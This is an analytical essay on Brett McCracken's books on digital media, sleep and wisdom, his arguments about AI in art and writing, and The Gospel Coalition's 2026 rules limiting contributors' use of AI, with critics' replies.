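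He and Ivan Mesa, TGC's editorial director, applied Postman's argument to smartphones in *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* (Crossway, 2025), a collection of essays. In an early chapter, Patrick Miller, a pastor, argues that television amused people but apps addict them, and calls the phone "a digital syringe". Other contributors argue that short videos are too slight to explain Christian doctrine, and that constant novelty weakens memory, including memory of the Bible. In the last part, on what churches should do, one writer recommends making good videos, while two others admire the Amish for deciding carefully which technologies to accept.

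McCracken wrote the introduction and a chapter called "Reconnect Information with Action". The introduction describes people scrolling from morning to night and argues that they can start to resist once they see that companies are selling their attention. The chapter takes up Postman's "information-action ratio", which compares how much people know with how much they can do about it. Postman thought news was useful mainly because people could act on it, until the telegraph brought distant stories they could only talk about. McCracken had already explained this in *The Wisdom Pyramid*, using protests in Venezuela and a snake in a Florida toilet as examples. The chapter probably grew out of that book, since it repeats his phrase about people being overstimulated but "underactivated".

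McCracken advises readers to limit their screen time and to pray, alone and in church, about news they cannot otherwise affect. Believers consider prayer a form of action, but they can pray about any headline, so prayer doesn't help them decide which ones to read. They have to rely on the screen-time limit for that. Postman's information-action ratio is also out of date in one respect, because a person who reads about an earthquake on a phone can send money to the survivors in a minute, which nobody could do when reading a telegraphed story in a newspaper.

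Matthew Wireman called the collection "timely and welcome" in *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, his review for TGC's own journal. Larry Locke, a business professor, wrote the most critical review, *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*, for Christian Scholar's Review. He thought the essays formed an unusually continuous argument, but found many of them too short, too thinly referenced and too one-sided, faults the contributors find in social media. He also warned that readers who take the book as a simple call to go back to older media could accuse the contributors of insincerity, since many of them make podcasts and online content.

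This applies to McCracken as much as anyone, because he directs communications for a very large website. He had already defended staying online in *The Wisdom Pyramid*, after considering whether to withdraw from the internet. He thinks Christians should stay online for the same reason that Christians in the Roman empire stayed to nurse plague victims at the risk of catching the plague. The comparison is imperfect, because the nurses were not also competing for clicks. But Locke's stronger criticism is that the collection lacks opposing views, and one essay by a Christian who thinks social media has done more good than harm would have improved it.

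A year after the book came out, McCracken said on TGC's podcast that a sequel about AI, *Prompting Ourselves to Death*, was already needed, but his next book was about sleep.

### Sleep and human limits

Zondervan Reflective published *The Wisdom of Sleep* on 4 August 2026. In *The Gift of Sleep*, an interview for Biola, McCracken told Ken Berding that the idea began with a sermon he heard in 2010, which left him wondering why God would make people who spend a third of their lives asleep. He said the book overlaps with his two earlier ones on the digital age, because phones now take up time that people should spend resting.

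George P. Wood (2026), in *Rest, God, and Us*, writes that McCracken reads two "books" together, nature and scripture, because he considers God the author of both. A few years earlier, McCracken told RAPT Interviews that he wanted to write about some part of nature in this way, perhaps while sitting by a river. *The Wisdom of Sleep* may have grown out of that plan, though he does not say so.

His treatment of dreams is an example of this method. A review on The Gospel Coalition's site quotes him on several scientific theories, including that the dreaming brain may be sorting the day's impressions, trying out new ideas or rehearsing possible futures. He sets these theories beside the Bible's stories of God guiding and warning people in dreams, which are the basis for the claim that God sometimes uses this brain activity.

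McCracken argues for human limits in the same way. People have to sleep, however important they think they are, and every night they lie still and helpless, as if dead. In the morning they get up restored, though they did nothing to earn it. McCracken takes this as a daily lesson that people are not God, and as a picture of death and resurrection. He therefore objects to treating sleep as a way to get more done the next day. He calls choosing to rest an act of resistance to a culture in which everyone is expected to be always available, and titles a chapter "Join the (Rest)istance".

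The biology of sleep shows that people have limits and suffer when they ignore them, which is a good argument against taking a phone to bed. It does not show that sleep is a lesson in humility, since animals with no obvious need for such a lesson also sleep. That meaning comes from the Psalms. McCracken would be unlikely to object, because his pyramid places the Bible below nature, as a more basic source of wisdom.

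In *Sleep as an Act of Faith*, an extract from the book, McCracken calls sleep a nightly invitation to practise "surrendered trust". He does not conclude that people with insomnia trust God too little, though they might draw that conclusion themselves. He notes in the extract that God sometimes works through sleeplessness too, and his first advice to Berding's readers who struggle with sleep was to see a doctor.

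## What he says about ChatGPT and AI in writing, art and daily life

McCracken published *The Wisdom Pyramid* nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. He could therefore draw on the book's distinction between knowledge and wisdom when he wrote about AI.

### Knowledge without wisdom

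He applied this distinction in *From Data to Discernment*, an essay for Logos, which makes Bible study software. It had appeared by 1 July 2024, when the Christian site Sharper Iron (2024) linked to it.

McCracken tells Christians not to fear AI and compares it to a research assistant. A pastor can ask it to parse Greek verbs, sort cross-references or follow a theme such as exile through the Bible. This saves time and, McCracken adds, may turn up things the pastor would have missed. He wants people to do the higher-level work themselves, such as making arguments and deciding which of several goods matters most.

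McCracken argues on religious grounds that AI will never be wise. He says that only humans bear God's image, and that although ChatGPT could probably list ten true facts about God, it can't worship him. If wisdom is the love and worship of God, it follows that AI can't be wise, however much it improves. A chatbot might give better advice than any pastor and still not be wise in McCracken's sense. But his definition also excludes an atheist doctor known for her good judgement, and readers who would call her wise will want some other reason for not calling a machine wise.

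McCracken also asked ChatGPT whether AI can be wise, and he cites its answer as support, writing that it seems to agree with him. It did answer that AI cannot replace human wisdom. But it also described empathy, creativity and moral judgement as "not yet within the reach of current artificial intelligence technology", whereas McCracken thinks they never will be. It is also odd for him to cite ChatGPT, since he thinks AI has no wisdom to offer on such a question.

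The essay also makes claims about what AI can do, some of which are now wrong. McCracken wrote that AI lacks the judgement to rank greater and lesser concerns. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, can give a pastor sensible advice on whether to deal first with a death in the congregation, a leaking roof or a complaint about the music.

McCracken also wrote that AI "does not create new knowledge". In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Erdős posed the question, so the result does not contradict McCracken's further claim that AI does not originate questions. McCracken himself seems to have dropped the claim about new knowledge. In March 2026 he recommended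 a documentary about Google DeepMind to readers of The Gospel Coalition (2026), writing that AI had already solved "previously unsolvable problems in chemistry".

The rest of the essay is advice on becoming wise. McCracken tells readers to slow down, love God and their neighbours more, and spend more time outdoors and with people in person. Most of this is in *The Wisdom Pyramid*, but AI gives him a better example of why slowness matters. A summary of *Crime and Punishment* will remind someone of the plot and themes, but the point of a novel includes the time spent reading it. He says the same of Job and the Psalms, which are poetry and lose a good deal when reduced to a list of ideas. This argument would hold even if AI were perfectly wise, because someone who read only its summary would still miss the experience of reading the novel.

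### Sarah, Hamlet and Holy Groove

McCracken took the idea further in his 2026 interview on The Gospel Coalition's *Silicon Spiritualities* podcast. The host, Christopher Watkin, asked him to imagine Sarah, a 17-year-old at his church who wants to be an illustrator. She has found that AI already makes better pictures than she does, and she wonders why she should keep drawing or study art at college.

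McCracken would tell Sarah that art is mostly about the process, including what the artist becomes through it. He would also tell her that art is a form of praise because it shows what the artist loves. He thinks AI will always depend on original human work. If everyone stopped making new things, AI would have less and less to draw on, and people like Sarah might become more valuable.

The value of the process is a good reason for Sarah to keep drawing, but it won't make anyone pay her. The argument about dependence is supposed to help with that, and it would if AI companies paid for the work they train on. McCracken's colleague Collin Hansen complained a few months later that the companies had taken the words of pastors, teachers and professors without permission or payment.

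McCracken himself asked whether AI is really so different from people, who also make new things by combining what they have read and seen. He left the question open, but *Hamlet*, which Watkin brought up later, suggests an answer. Shakespeare took the story from an old Danish legend, so the play is a remix too. McCracken admires the film *Hamnet*, which connects the play with the death of Shakespeare's son, and he is moved that a particular man had his own reasons for telling the story. He would do better to distinguish human work from AI's by those reasons than by originality.

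Watkin asked what would change if people learned that an AI had written *Hamlet*, with every word the same. McCracken, an auteurist critic, said it would make a world of difference to him, because part of the play's beauty is knowing that a human soul is behind it. He gave the real example of Holy Groove, an AI-made act whose Christian songs are popular on Spotify. He finds the songs beautiful and easy to listen to, but he lost interest when he learned where they came from. He has only a few minutes a day for music, and he sees giving his attention to art as a way of loving his neighbour.

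McCracken admits that AI-made art can stir real emotion, so he isn't objecting to how the music sounds. It is still reasonable to care whether a person made it, just as people care whether a friend really wrote a letter. But somebody decided to make Holy Groove's songs, and McCracken doesn't consider whether that person is a neighbour too. His example also shows why honest labelling matters, because he enjoyed the music until he found out it was made with AI.

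He said AI companions will imitate feelings as well as Oscar-winning actors do, but that acting an emotion is different from having one. He thinks only a being with a body can have emotions. He also thinks AI cannot truly suffer, and that suffering and knowing one will die are a large part of how people become wise. His examples are Job and Psalm 90, which asks God to teach people to number their days. He thinks even an AI with something like self-awareness would lack this source of wisdom.

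The comparison with actors shows that a convincing display is poor evidence of a feeling, but not that the feeling is absent. Actors have feelings too. McCracken therefore has to rely on the claim about bodies, which is awkward for a Christian. Christians believe that God loved people long before he took a human body in Jesus, and Luke's Gospel describes joy among the angels. McCracken could reply that he means only human emotions, but then AI lacks them by definition, and it might still have some other kind.

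### Good and useless friction

Watkin then raised an objection to McCracken's love of process. In the Reformation, someone could have complained that printing made books too easy to produce and deprived monks of the precious labour of copying them. McCracken accepted the comparison. He said friction, the slow and effortful part of a task, matters because of how it forms the person, and is not good in itself. Copying had probably formed the monks, so printing involved a loss, but it also gave many more people the hard work of sitting alone with a Bible and trying to understand it.

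That morning McCracken's reading plan had given him three chapters of Numbers, which he admitted were not the most stimulating. ChatGPT could have summarized them in thirty seconds, but he thinks he would have gained less that way. But he would happily let AI read the terms and conditions of a new subscription and warn him about anything worrying.

These cases are easy because tasks like reading terms and conditions rarely make anyone a better person. Skilled work is harder to judge. McCracken told Watkin that AI was already helping to mix and edit songs, which he considered a good use, though he worried that small uses would lead to bigger ones. But mixing is a sound engineer's craft, and years of doing it train the ear. Similarly, the Logos essay treats parsing Greek as laborious work that AI can lighten, but a seminary student who never does it will never learn Greek. McCracken sees the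 value of friction most readily in his own work of reading and writing.

In a March 2026 article for The Gospel Coalition, he also recommended six films and a television series about AI. In *The AI Doc*, the director Daniel Roher is about to become a father and tries to find out whether AI will cure diseases or bring the apocalypse. McCracken found the film dizzying and "short on answers", but thought it captured how much is at stake. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* is a violent comedy by Gore Verbinski about a man who comes back from the future to put safeguards on AI. McCracken thinks it is less about the future than about people's existing bad habits, which he describes with the title of his book, *Scrolling Ourselves to Death*.

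He was most impressed by the series, *Pluribus*, in which an alien infection joins nearly everyone on earth into a single mind. The mind is always smiling and tries to give the few immune people whatever they want. McCracken compares this to the flattery of chatbots and writes that life among such servants would be closer to hell than heaven. This fits his view of friction, since a companion who never refuses anything gives people no practice in patience. He told Watkin that the show's creator, Vince Gilligan, has said it isn't about AI, but McCracken still calls it mostly a commentary on AI.

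McCracken is also a contributor to *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), a collection edited by Hansen and Skyler Flowers. It covers work, art, community and death, and explains how LLMs work before judging their uses. Hansen uses "apocalypse" in its old sense of a revelation, because he thinks AI is showing people that they were never meant to be computers. The publisher says the book's approach "isn't Christianity against the machine". A month before the book was due, McCracken announced a policy that sounded more opposed to AI than that description suggests.

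### The rules for TGC's writers

McCracken's *Our Line in the Sand on AI*, published in early August 2026, contains the guidelines that TGC's editors wrote for contributors. Writers may use AI to check spelling. They may also use it as they would a search engine, to look up a fact or find a source, but they must check what it gives them. They may not use it to come up with ideas, do any further research, outline, write or edit. The editors warn them about programs such as Grammarly, which change wording as well as correct errors. TGC will not publish anything its editors suspect or confirm is wholly or partly AI-generated, and it may remove articles it has already published.

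There had been at least one earlier case. In a talk to pastors that The Gospel Coalition released as a podcast, Hansen said that TGC had commissioned an important article about AI a few months earlier. After the first round of edits, the other editors noticed six or seven signs that an AI had written it. The author admitted using a prompt and saw nothing wrong with that.

McCracken's article is much angrier than the Logos essay. He calls AI's output "soulless slop" and says that calling sentences an AI has arranged "writing" is an offence to the word. Yet he had told Watkin that what AI produces in five seconds is often "almost as good or better" than what he spends days on. These statements are compatible because he grants in the article that AI can pass for a brilliant writer, and objects to where the words come from. He sees writing as an act of love and worship that often involves suffering,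 and he does not think AI can love, worship or suffer.

His other reasons are more practical. He fears that people who hand over their writing to AI will lose the ability to write and then to read, which would be a crisis for a religion based on a book. He also expects human writing to become more valuable as the internet fills with AI writing. He quotes TGC's managing editor, Megan Hill, who points out that a writer can now find the weaknesses in an argument without showing it to anyone. Hill thinks something is lost even when the AI has written none of the words, because asking someone for criticism takes both people's time and makes the writer vulnerable. This is the best argument in the article for banning AI editing, since it would hold even if the AI were an excellent editor.

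McCracken accepts AI for other tasks, such as building websites, cleaning up spreadsheets and recommending restaurants, although he says asking a knowledgeable friend might be more rewarding. He uses LLMs regularly. He and his wife had Claude draw up a schedule for introducing their seven-month-old to solid foods, which saved them hours of searching.

### Who gets an editor?

The blogger Tim Challies gave the most useful reply, in *TGC, AI, and the Democratization of Competence* (2026). He also rejects AI as a ghostwriter, but he points out that almost every published book and magazine column has been edited, and that large institutions can pay for editors while most individual writers cannot. If TGC replaced its editors with ChatGPT, a machine would be replacing people, but for a pastor with a blog, Challies writes, AI "is replacing the lack of an editor". The guidelines advise writers to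 ask a well-read friend or an English teacher at church. Challies thinks this is hard to do, especially for people who write a lot or live where few people read well.

He gives the example of Aaron Renn, a Christian writer who writes his articles himself but uses AI to criticise drafts, anticipate objections and check facts and grammar. Challies leans towards Renn's practice but says he is still deciding.

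This objection only partly works against TGC's own rules, because anyone TGC publishes will get a human editor. It is much stronger against McCracken's larger claim that AI editing takes the community out of writing, since a pastor with nobody to ask has no such community to lose. Renn's method also doesn't exclude other people, because a writer can put a draft through Claude and then give the improved version to a friend. TGC forbids using Claude this way even when a friend and an editor will also read the draft.

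A week after the announcement, Hansen defended the policy on The Gospel Coalition with an analogy from baseball. In the 1990s, the first players to take steroids gained an advantage. That advantage disappeared once hundreds of hitters and pitchers were taking them, but clean players felt they needed drugs just to keep their jobs. The pressure spread to the minor leagues, the colleges and 15-year-olds trying to make a high school team. Hansen thinks AI puts the same pressure on a 15-year-old with an essay to write. Everyone else in the class is using it, the school can't enforce its rules, and an honest student gets a B+ while the others get an easy A.

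The analogy works well for schools, where essays exist to train students and marks are partly a competition. It is less convincing for published articles, because readers benefit when every article gets clearer, while nobody benefits when every hitter gets stronger. The student in Hansen's example also has AI write the whole essay, which Challies and Renn would both condemn, so the analogy doesn't address their case for AI as an editor. Hansen reports that some of his wisest friends and closest collaborators think the ban on research and editing goes too far, and that critics are sure TGC will change the ban within two years.

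*Christianity Today* (2026) had already published a similar policy to TGC's on 9 April. Its writers may use AI as a search engine if they check every source, but not for pitching, outlining, arguing or phrasing. It bans Grammarly but explicitly allows AI to transcribe interviews, which TGC's guidelines do not mention. Both publications will reject an article on suspicion of prohibited AI use. *Christianity Today* adds that detection programs make mistakes and that it will assume the best of its writers. TGC would do well to say the same, since some people write polished prose without AI. Neither publication can do much about a writer who asks Claude for an outline and then writes every sentence himself.

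In September 2026, WORLD's *The Gospel Coalition confirms grant from anti-AI nonprofit* reported on TGC's funding. A grant does not show that a donor influenced the rules, and *Christianity Today* had reached nearly the same rules months earlier.

TGC's guidelines allow less use of AI than McCracken encouraged in the Logos essay. He had already reserved arguments for humans there, so the ban on AI outlines and theses is not new, but the limits on research are. In the essay, he encouraged pastors to have AI trace a theme through scripture, partly because it might find something they had missed. A pastor writing about that theme for TGC may use AI to find a verse but not to identify the pattern. McCracken could distinguish studying the Bible from writing for publication, but pastors often write from their study notes, and the guidelines don't cover notes made with AI's help. He also praised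 Claude for consolidating and summarising what is known about feeding a baby, but a TGC writer may not ask it to do the same for an article.
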